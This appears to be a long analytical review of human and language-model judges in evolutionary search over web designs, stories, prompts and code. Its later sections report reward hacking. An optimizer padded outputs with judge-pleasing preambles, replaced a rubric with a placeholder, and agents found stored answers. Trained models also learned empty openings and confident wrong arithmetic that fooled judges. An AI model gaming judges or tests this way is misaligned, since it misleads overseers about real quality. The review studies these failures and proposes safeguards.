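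More flexible models can learn that people like headings of medium size, but only if people have seen some that were too large. Features that always occur together cause a related problem. If every symmetrical picture in the training set also had strong contrast, the choices don't show whether people liked the symmetry or the contrast, and the search may produce many pictures with the wrong one.

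Selection makes such errors worse because it favours candidates that the model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this effect.

People's tastes also change. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, found that preferences "easily change in interaction", so even a model that fits someone's early choices perfectly may be out of date by the end of a long session. When a model learns from several people's choices, a bold design that half of them love and half hate gets an average score, and the search may settle on something bland. Picbreeder avoided this by letting users branch.

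The usual remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons as the search proceeds. For example, every few generations a person can compare 50 new pairs from the current population, which takes about 25 minutes. Before adding these choices to the training data, the team can check how many the model predicted correctly. If accuracy has fallen from 75% to 55%, the model is no longer useful for the current population. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so this check will detect a large drop but not a gradual decline.

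### People steering a language-model search

People can also help a search without scoring anything. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for program evolution in the style of AlphaEvolve, where code still computes the score. The user can suggest a change in plain language, merge two programs, ban an unpromising line of descent, or pause the search.

In a demonstration, one of the researchers used EvoMaestro for seven days on an optimization problem with a 50-second time limit. The best of the first 92 automatically generated programs scored about 44,000. He noticed that the best programs he inspected ran for at most 20 seconds, so he told the generator to make programs keep searching until just before the limit. The next version scored 44,500. Merging the earlier best program with one that used a different method gave 45,000, and the best of more than 200 programs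 reached 45,800.

The running times show what a person can contribute even when the score is exact, because the score didn't reveal that the programs were wasting more than half of their time. But Liang and colleagues report no run without the person, so some or all of the 4% gain might have come from continuing the search. They present the demonstration only as an illustration. A control would be fairly easy, since the same system could generate another 200 programs unaided.

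In a user study by Liang and colleagues, 12 participants each spent 25 minutes with EvoMaestro and 25 minutes with the interface of ShinkaEvolve, an existing evolution system. Participants rated EvoMaestro higher for helping them understand the search (6.20 versus 4.65 out of 7), and its median workload score was lower (3.08 versus 4.25). With ShinkaEvolve, participants could only write down what they would have changed, so Liang and colleagues state that the study didn't compare the quality of the resulting programs. Several participants said that being able to intervene made them trust the results more, which would be a problem if their interventions didn't improve the results.

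*Context Over Compute: Human-in-the-Loop Outperforms Iterative Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Interview Answer Quality* (2026) compares results with and without human input, though it refines single answers rather than evolving a population. A language model improved each of 50 answers to job interview questions twice, once by itself and once with a person answering its follow-up questions. The versions with human input did better. The person supplied facts that the model couldn't have known, which is a different benefit from human judgement. GPT-4o-mini was the main model for both writing and evaluation, and it may favour answers with more personal detail.

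### When a model takes the person's place

Miyazaki and colleagues also ran their robot experiment using as the judge a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. Ordinary random mutation produced the robots. The model and the students started from the same populations and compared the same pairs in the first generation.

The students and the model agreed on 43% of pairs for "adorably", 56% for "solemnly" and 62% for "weirdly". Overall, they agreed on 145 of 270 choices (54%), which isn't clearly better than chance. Each student worked alone, so we don't know whether two students would have agreed more often. The final robots still had some similarities, as both kinds of selection produced near-square robots for "solemnly" and wide, spreading movements for "weirdly". But the students' solemn robots were dense, while the model's were often hollow. Nobody outside the experiment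 judged which robots fitted the words better.

Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Picbreeder in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replacing its users with vision-language models. Their website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports how widely each collection of pictures spread across a space of visual features. The human collection scored 0.681, a single model in the default setting 0.614, and random selection 0.612. Using 1,000 separate agents raised the score to 0.665. These scores measure variety, not quality, but they suggest that one model's choices produced almost no more variety than random ones.

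The models also rated the pictures. In one run, every picture at the top of the leaderboard showed the lid of a soda can from above and had a perfect rating of 5. A human user might well publish one such picture, but would probably get bored before filling the page with them.

### Whether fluent text sways people too

Replacing a model judge with a person doesn't remove bias if people and models like the same superficial things. In EvoMaestro, participants gave their highest rating, 6.42 out of 7, to a chat feature that explains code in plain language. Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. Their study measured how useful people found the explanations but didn't measure whether they were correct.

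Experts slightly preferred longer proposals in Ideation Arena and were initially enthusiastic about AI-written ideas in the execution study. Both results suggest that fluent writing may sway raters, though neither result isolates its effect. Rewriting all the candidates in one style, as Si and colleagues did, removes differences in tone but not false claims stated confidently.

A preference model trained on these choices would inherit the bias and could enlarge it. In the formula above, the 55.8% preference for the longer proposal in Ideation Arena corresponds to a score difference of 0.23. If a search made a text longer by the same amount ten times without improving it, a linear model would add 2.3 points and predict that 91% of people prefer the padded version to the original.

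## Interface design and writing improved by a model critic

Fitting a preference model takes hundreds of human choices. A quicker way to build someone's taste into a search is to write it down as criteria and have a language model apply them. People have tried this with web pages, which the model can open in a browser, and with stories and poems.

### A critic that opens the page

One detailed account is a post on Anthropic's engineering blog. Harness Guide, a website that summarizes such posts, credits it to Prithvi Rajasekaran and dates it to March 2026. On their own, Anthropic's Claude models tended to make web pages that worked but looked bland, and they confidently praised their work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore split the job between two agents, a generator that writes the page and a critic that judges it and explains what is wrong.

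Both agents receive the same four criteria:

- Design quality means that the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality means that the page shows deliberate choices. Stock components fail, as do typical signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft covers spacing, contrast, colour harmony and the hierarchy of headings and text.
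- Functionality means that users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Design quality and originality count for more than the other two criteria, because Claude already did well on those. To calibrate the critic, Rajasekaran put graded examples into its prompt, each with a detailed breakdown of the scores. The examples brought the critic's grades closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and made the grades more stable from round to round.

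In each round, the critic explores the live page in a web browser, takes screenshots, scores it on each criterion and writes a critique. The generator then refines the page if the scores are rising, or starts again with a different look if they aren't. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. The generator keeps reworking a single page, whereas FunSearch maintains a population.

### Whether later rounds were better

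The critic's scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off below the maximum. Rajasekaran thought later pages tended to be better, but regularly preferred a middle one to the last. The pages also became more complicated as the generator responded to the critiques. Saving every version and letting a person choose would avoid most of these problems, and looking through 15 pages takes a few minutes.

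The post's most striking example is a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had made a clean, dark landing page that was polished but unsurprising. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors move between galleries through doorways. Rajasekaran had not seen such a leap when a model generated a page in a single attempt. The change is impressive, but the ninth version might have been easier to use for finding practical information such as opening hours.

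The criteria also affected the pages directly because they were in the generator's prompt. Including the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. The first page of a run, made before any critique, was already noticeably better than one made without the criteria, so part of the improvement came from better instructions rather than the loop.

Nobody measured how large that part was. Rajasekaran gives no scores by round and no ratings from other people. The post also lacks a control in which a person picks the best of ten or so independent pages, all made with the criteria in the prompt. Rajasekaran wrote the criteria, chose the examples and judged the results, so the post is evidence that a loop can move towards one person's taste, which may be enough for that person's own website.

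It would be practical to have outside designers compare the first and last rounds of Anthropic's loop blind. About 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference. For *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers made 1,019 blind pairwise judgements on 185 tasks, choosing which set of designs they would hand to a client. Even at two minutes per judgement, that is less than three hours of work per designer. They chose the Design Anything system over one competitor in 82% of judgements, over another in 70%, and over a third in 51%. In that last comparison, they chose the competitor in 37% of judgements and the rest were ties.

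### Faults and taste

The critic was more clearly useful when it could test something that wasn't a matter of taste, such as whether a game character moves. Rajasekaran had a single agent build a program for making video games, then gave the same request to a larger system with a planner, a generator and a critic that clicked through the running program. In the single agent's version, the game characters didn't respond to input. The larger system produced a game that a person could play, at more than 20 times the cost. Its planner also wrote a much more ambitious specification, so the improvement can't all be credited to the critic.

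The critic took several rounds of tuning. Early versions found real problems and then approved the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to prevent them. In a later project to build a music production program, the critic found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Because Claude can't hear, the critic's feedback on musical taste was less useful.

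### How far designers agree with each other

A critic tuned to one person's taste is useful to others only to the extent that they share it. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed most on forms (72%) and least on screens such as logins and media players (54–57%).

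Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They disagreed over light or dark themes, sparse or dense screens, and decorative images or plain layouts that keep attention on the task. The two museum pages differ in a similar way, so professional designers might well split over them too.

GPT-5 matched an individual designer's choice 57.7% of the time, not far below the 62.4% rate at which another designer did. But another designer is a weak standard, because a judge that always sided with the majority could match a random designer up to about 75% of the time, by the reasoning applied earlier to Ideation Arena. GPT-5 was well below this ceiling, unlike most of the judges of research ideas.

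In the normal model, 57.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. If GPT-5 picked the best of a thousand screens, its choice would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on a particular designer's scale. A second designer choosing for the first would reach about 1.2, compared with 3.2 if the first designer chose for themselves.

Examples of a person's taste helped only a little. Peng and colleagues showed GPT-5 a designer's choices on eight similar pairs, which raised its agreement with that designer from 57.7% to 58.9%, a gain about the size of the sampling error. A small scoring model trained on 360 of one designer's choices reached 60.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same model trained on 7,200 choices from all 20 designers. Rajasekaran's examples included detailed scores, which may teach a critic more than bare choices, but these results suggest that calibration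 alone may not help much.

### Model judges on working web pages

In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the task is to compare complete web pages. The paper starts from pairs collected on a public site where users request a page and vote between two models' attempts. Two experts judged 100 of these pairs again, with ties allowed. They agreed with each other 65% of the time and with the original user only 53% of the time.

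Li and colleagues then wrote a checklist for each request. On 50 pairs, experts who used the checklists agreed 92% of the time. The checklists probably helped the experts notice details they had missed, but they also fixed the judging criteria in advance. The benchmark's 654 final labels come from this method, so they are better evidence of whether a page does what the user asked than of whether it looks good.

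People matched these labels 84.6% of the time. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched them 70.3% of the time when it compared two pages and much less often when it graded each page separately. Its accuracy also depended on what it saw:

| Input to GPT-4.1 | Grading one page at a time | Comparing two pages |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 54.6% | 60.6% |
| Code only | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| Code and screenshot | 60.9% | 70.3% |

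Ties account for some of the gap between models and people. They make up 109 of the 654 labels, so a judge that never calls a tie can score at most 83.3%.

The table suggests that Anthropic's critic, which grades one page at a time from what it sees in the browser, might give more reliable verdicts if it compared each new page with the previous one. Seeing the page may also help little, since judges given a screenshot and the code did barely better than judges given only the code. Those screenshots showed only the page as it first loaded, but Li and colleagues also tested an agent that worked through the checklists in a browser. It matched the labels 60.6% of the time, no better than GPT-4.1 grading single pages.

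Some of the judges' mistakes came from reading requests too literally. One request called for a row where users could rate a "Demonstration". The page had a row for rating a "Presentation", which people accepted as equivalent and the models rejected. In a separate set of 502 checks on whether a page could do a given task, the browser agent and GPT-4.1 reading the code were each right 75.1% of the time. The agent sometimes got lost and reported working features as broken, while GPT-4.1 more often approved code that looked relevant but didn't work.

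Those models date from 2025, and newer ones agree with people more often. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 reached 0.40 against the majority vote of human annotators. It gave a positive verdict in 43% of the cases where people had given a negative one, and Rajasekaran saw similar leniency in Claude. One added sentence asking for conservative judgements raised GPT-5.4's kappa to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, and human experts reached 0.72 with each other. The designers in DesignPref reached only 0.25 on the same scale, presumably because choosing between two screens is more a matter of taste.

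### Users' behaviour and designers' edits

Designers' votes are a substitute for measuring how people use a page. Companies measure this with A/B tests, which show two versions to different groups of users and count how many in each group take the desired action. In *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?*, Jeon and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the winners of such tests from 300 pairs of real interfaces, and found that the models had a limited understanding of how the designs affected users. An A/B test is a good held-out check for a shop's checkout page, but a page can also win because of a misleading button.

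Votes also discard most of what a designer knows. If both screens are flawed, a vote identifies the less bad one but doesn't record what to fix. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 professional designers instead wrote comments, sketched on the screen or edited the design. Pairs of original and improved screens made from this feedback caused less disagreement than ordinary rankings.

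Models trained on the sketches and edits also produced interfaces that human judges preferred to those from models trained on rankings, and the best of them beat GPT-5. This supports the use of written critiques in Anthropic's loop, as does the earlier finding that MADE drew better charts with comments than with scores alone. But the quality of a critique depends on how well the model can identify what is wrong.

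### A grid of stories

A loop that uses one critic to improve one page can end up with a single style. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes QDAIF, an early attempt to avoid this in writing by searching for a varied collection of good texts instead of a single best one. The search sorts texts into a grid of cells, or niches, and keeps the best text in each.

For one task, short stories about a spy and a politician, the grid is a line of 20 cells running from romance to horror. Each step goes like this:

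1. The system picks a story from the grid at random and puts it in a prompt as an example, and the generator writes a new one.
2. A language model answers yes or no to a question about whether the new story is good and on topic. The quality score comes from the probability it assigns to each answer.
3. The same model chooses between romance and horror, and the probabilities determine the story's cell.
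4. If the cell is empty or holds a story with a lower score, the new story takes the place. Otherwise the system discards it.

Other grids sorted stories by whether the ending was happy or tragic, and opinion pieces about eating vegetables by how positive they were. After 2,000 steps, QDAIF clearly beat several simpler methods on the sum of the best quality score from each cell.

### What human readers thought

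Six people, all co-authors of the paper or their colleagues, then read 140 texts from the experiments without knowing which method had produced them. Two readers rated each text from 1 to 5 and sorted it by kind, giving 280 annotations. The table shows four of the methods, with 15 texts each. The last column combines the ratings with the number of kinds of text the readers found.

| Method | Average quality (1–5) | Quality and variety combined |
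|---|---|---|
| Same hand-written examples in every prompt, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| Evolution for quality only | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Random search | 3.30 | 0.606 |

Human readers didn't find the advantage for QDAIF that the model's scores had shown. A fixed prompt with a few good examples and no search did as well as QDAIF on the combined measure and slightly better on quality, although 15 texts are too few to separate methods this close. Readers liked the texts evolved for quality alone less than those from the fixed prompt, so selecting on the judge's score may have made the texts worse.

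The model was much better at judging a text's category than its quality. It agreed with a human reader about the category 73% of the time, the same rate at which two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the model agreed with them 95% of the time.

Its quality scores rose with the human ratings over most of the range, but scores between 0.995 and 1 had no correlation with the ratings. The researchers suspect that some texts had features that earned a high score without making the text good. This is especially harmful in a search, because once a cell holds a story that scores 0.995, only stories from the unreliable range can replace it.

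In two other experiments, the judge's totals and the human ratings diverged. When the researchers started the search without hand-written examples, the judge's total was about as high, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. On the romance–horror grid, increasing the generator's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the human rating from 3.43 to 4.03 but lowered the judge's total.

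The researchers also had GPT-4 write and score poems, using a grid of five forms and five moods. The basic search scored 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for 200 random poems. But when they told GPT-4 which form and mood to write in, the search did about as well as asking for poems of each kind without evolving them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* later reported a gain in creative writing from checklist training, but that experiment trained a model instead of evolving texts, so it doesn't show whether a search like QDAIF beats a good prompt.

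### What keeping variety protects against

In QDAIF, a horror story competes only with other horror stories, so a horror style that the judge scores highly can't replace the romances. Without this separation, whatever the judge scores highest can take over, as the soda can lids did when models replaced Picbreeder's users. A human reader can also look through a grid of 20 different stories in one sitting and ignore the model's quality scores.

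The grid does less about drift. In the earlier ten-round example, the score rose by 32.6 points, of which 0.3 came from better quality. If each round's thousand rewrites are instead split evenly among ten cells that evolve separately, each cell keeps the best of 100, and the expected maximum falls from 3.24 to about 2.51. After ten rounds, the score in each cell has risen by about 25 points, of which 0.25 came from better quality. Drift and improvement are both about a quarter slower, so the ratio between them is the same.

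If the judge overrates florid prose, the grid will therefore fill with florid romances and horror stories. QDAIF's cells are also less separate than those in the example, since a rewrite of a story in one cell can end up in another and keep the original's stylistic flaws.

The grid preserves variety only along the dimensions someone chose. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. They suggest asking a language model to propose dimensions that people would care about, which could help with such omissions but leaves the choice to another model.

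To judge quality, they suggest using several different models, hoping that their blind spots differ. The benefit depends on how much they differ, and combining judges helped Mahdavi and colleagues only a little when they selected proofs.

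## Loops that raised the judge's score without raising quality

Researchers discovered QDAIF's unreliable top scores while trying to produce better stories. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, is mainly about such failures. Wahi spent several months running loops in which one language model rewrites a prompt and another helps score the result. Most of the prompts were instructions for an agent reviewing contracts or checking documents against company policy, and one was for a judge rating code.

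Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a bad instruction in a shared prompt can do more harm than a bad answer to one user, because it affects every answer that follows.

### How the loop works

PROCTOR, the latest version of the system, keeps one prompt at a time and changes it in small steps:

1. A coordinating agent runs the prompt on a suite of test cases and records which ones pass. Depending on the suite, a judge, a script or both do the marking. The agent then splits the cases once into a training set and a held-out set.
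2. A second model, the Critic, reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong.
3. A third model, the Optimizer, turns that explanation into a small edit to the prompt.
4. Ordinary code checks the edit. For example, it rejects edits that change too much at once or alter the required output format.
5. A fourth model, the Teacher, reads the edit and accepts or rejects it, but can't overrule the code. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts.
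6. The coordinating agent applies the edit, reruns the suite and keeps the change if the training pass rate hasn't fallen.

The loop stops after three rounds without improvement. Some of the failures below come from earlier versions that lacked these safeguards. A second, simpler loop rewrote the code judge's prompt to make its scores match reference scores.

### What went wrong

In the policy suites, human reviewers had explained why each clause broke the rules, and a judge checked whether the agent's explanation meant the same thing. The Optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge scored highly. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding faulty clauses did not improve.

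The size of that jump is uncertain. A single set of cases would need at least 65 to give both percentages, but the policy suites had between 9 and 19. Wahi may have combined several suites, or the two percentages may cover different cases.

The loop that tuned the code judge measured success by the average distance between the judge's marks and the reference marks, on a scale from 1 to 5. An early version of the optimizer replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without marks, and the program reading its replies filled in a 3 for each missing mark. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the placeholder.

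A judge that gives every program a 3 can have the lowest average error, because a safe guess is rarely far off. Suppose experts give four programs 2, 3, 4 and 3, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5. The generous judge's average error is 1.5, while that of a constant 3 is only 0.5. Measuring the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' would have exposed the problem, since a constant doesn't vary with the experts' marks.

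A wrong label did more damage. A program converted the reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a certain piece of text. If the text was missing, the program marked the clause as acceptable, even when the reviewer had written that it was unacceptable. One agreement lacked the tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported this, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm, and the loop then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Even a perfect judge would have made the same mistake, because the label it was given was wrong.

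In some early runs, agents found stored copies of the answers and scored 100% on suites where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

The code judge agreed with the reference marks on 80% of the tuning set but only 51.9% of the full set, or 28 of 54 directories. If the full set includes the 15 tuning directories, 12 of which matched, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. However, senior engineers marked only 15 of the 54 directories, apparently the same ones used for tuning, and a language model marked the rest, so the judge may have done worse partly because the labels changed. Wahi's report is also inconsistent about the size of the tuning set, which it gives as 10 in one place.

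### Five attempts to repair the judge

The code judge was too generous. One program kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never freed it, so it would eventually crash. An expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, while the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming. Another program silently discarded every error, which the judge described as defensive.

Wahi tried to fix the judge in five revisions after the original prompt:

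| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each mark | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum mark for server code that leaks memory | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum mark for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the mark instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

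Only the last change helped, and it didn't alter the rubric. A language model writes its output in order, so if the mark comes first, the explanation can only justify it. Round 4 also asked for more reasoning, but the output format apparently still put the mark first, which may be why the request had little effect.

Wahi concludes that taking a choice away from the model works better than asking it to choose well. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Round 6 has only three more matches than the original prompt and five more than round 5. Even if the new order changed the result on only those five directories, all for the better, five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. The fall in average error is more convincing, although it comes from one run on one family of models and mostly measures agreement with another model's marks.

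### A run in which the gains held up

The loop did better on the largest suite, 100 contract-editing cases, where it raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones. None of PROCTOR's safeguards had to intervene. Wahi regards this as the only result in the report that supports a claim of generalization, and thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence.

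The 11.1-point gain was nine cases, and the 10.5-point gain was two cases out of 19. Rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case, so a gain of two is weak evidence. One case fewer or more would have made the second gain 5.3 or 15.8 points, so the near match between the two gains is partly luck.

A judge marked both the training and held-out cases against written requirements, so a prompt tuned to the judge's preferences would have scored higher on both. The held-out scores can show whether the prompt overfit the training cases, but not whether the contracts were better.

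### How much the field report can support

Wahi is the only author, and the systems run on internal infrastructure that he can't release, so nobody outside has checked the results. Every model came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The model that scored 39 of the 54 code directories had been tuned until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. That error is sizable compared with the best judge's error of 0.57.

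The report also counts the deleted rubric among 13 changes that its automatic checks rejected or reversed. Elsewhere, it says the loop promoted the prompt with the deleted rubric and only a human audit caught it. The count may therefore include incidents from before the checks existed.

These weaknesses cast more doubt on how often the failures happen than on how they happen. An engineer could trace each failure step by step to its cause, such as a missing mark being turned into a 3. But the report can't show how common such failures are or how much search it takes to produce them. Measuring that requires controlled experiments.

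### How quality rises and then falls

The main controlled evidence on how the amount of search matters is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used OpenAI's now very old GPT-3 models. Paying people to score millions of answers would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" model to define true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, selected answers by the proxy's score, and measured how the gold score changed.

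For best-of-n selection, they measured the amount of optimization by how far selection moves the output from what the model would normally write. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for the best of n answers is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of this number, the gain in true quality follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α is how steeply quality rises at first, and β is how quickly further selection reduces the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

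| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

The earlier selection formula, which assumes normally distributed quality, bias and noise, never produces such a fall, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The preference model that kept favouring bigger poster headings failed in the same way.

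More training comparisons and larger proxies both led to higher true quality. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also estimated the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning, where the curve has a slightly different shape. If the total distance d is split into k equal stages with new data at each, the gain increases by β·d·log k. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

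Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much stronger gold model of 70 billion parameters, and worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further search has no more information to use. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

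Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 prompts, and recorded the highest true quality that each proxy reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That formula rises by only 40% over the range tested, although the data grew 500-fold. It fitted well for three sizes of proxy, even when added noise made about a third of the comparisons wrong. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxies almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. True quality was itself measured by a model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

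An evolutionary loop can go much further than best-of-n with the same number of samples. Keeping the best of 10,000 answers drawn at once gives a divergence of about 8.2. Ten rounds of 1,000 rewrites, each starting from the last winner, can reach as much as 59, measured against ten rounds of rewriting without selection. This extra distance lets evolution find things that sampling never would, but it also takes candidates far outside the range that either experiment tested. For prompts, the number of edits doesn't reliably measure distance because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change a model's behaviour a lot and a long addition may hardly matter.

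### Essays that the judge liked and people didn't

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a loop much closer to those in this report and used human readers. They started with 23 college application essays by real applicants. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

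The human readers were 23 native English speakers with humanities backgrounds. They used the same rubric. Three of them read each essay, and nobody saw two drafts from the same chain.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the readers' scores were much lower and fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both the judge's and the readers' scores kept rising. GPT-4 also scored its own drafts too generously, but the readers' scores rose for the later drafts.

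A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the readers'. The model's own biases therefore can't fully explain the gap between the first judge and the readers. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier drafts the writer and the judge could see. The gap was clear when both saw the same number and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers, even though one of them had more context. With only 23 essays per setting, a real gap could still have gone undetected. But judging each draft without the earlier conversation takes no extra work, so it is worth doing anyway.

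### Training that collapsed to almost nothing

A judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded responses that it found to agree with a reference solution. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model being trained had learned to write only a stock opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the judge kept accepting.

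They then gave a range of judges ten empty responses of this sort, including single punctuation marks. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, OpenAI's o1 0.9% and Claude 4 0.7%. A judge with a low average can still accept a particular response much more often. On another set of questions, o1 accepted one of these responses 10.8% of the time.

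Taking a majority vote or asking the judge to reason first didn't reliably help, but retraining the judge did. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 160,000 ordinary training examples and added 20,000 responses that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, including ones that weren't in the training data, and agreed with people as well as before. This fixes a known weakness but doesn't protect against others that the next search may find.

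### Self-play against judges in 2026

The wrong answers needn't look strange. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school-level maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. The model was then trained to write more answers like those it had accepted and fewer like those it had rejected. An exact check of the final answers, used in neither judging nor training, measured how many were right.

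The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers fell from 21% to 20%. The accepted wrong answers had a clean structure and bad arithmetic. They became shorter on average, so padding didn't cause the higher acceptance rate. When Zhou rewarded passing the exact check instead, the acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

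Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

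Every judge became easier to fool, including the larger one and those from other companies. If the three judges on the panel had made mistakes independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. They unanimously accepted 55%, so their mistakes were correlated.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed its reasoning. When the models could reason, they got 76–88% of the answers right, and the judge's acceptance rate was only 9 to 13 percentage points above their accuracy. This gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the acceptance rate can overstate accuracy most when the generator is usually wrong, as on open research problems.

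These judges are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the exact rates won't carry over to them. But a high benchmark ranking doesn't make a judge safe to optimize against. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a scoring model ranked first on one benchmark could be led to rate meaningless text above GPT-5's answers.

### Ways to detect and limit drift

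| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People score a held-out sample | Gains that people can't see | Faults that people also overlook | Hours of reading |
| A different judge for the final test | Quirks of the judge that guided the search | Errors the two judges share | A few model calls per finalist |
| Mechanical checks that overrule the judge | Broken output and forbidden changes | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Almost nothing to run, some work to maintain |
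| Test cases that no honest answer can pass | Leaked answers | Answers written to please the judge | One written case per suite |
| Early stopping | Quality that declines late in the search | Exploits that the search finds early | Some lost improvement |

Only people can settle whether an essay or a design has improved for people, and hiring them costs less than it may seem. For each model, the study by Pan and colleagues needed up to 1,449 readings (483 essays, three readers each). If a reading takes five minutes, that is about 120 hours, or $3,000 at the study's rate of $25 an hour. To check only whether its loop works, a team could have people score the first and last drafts from one setting. That takes 138 readings, which is under 12 hours and under $300.

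With blind readers, a sample this small will reveal a large decline, but probably not a slight one.

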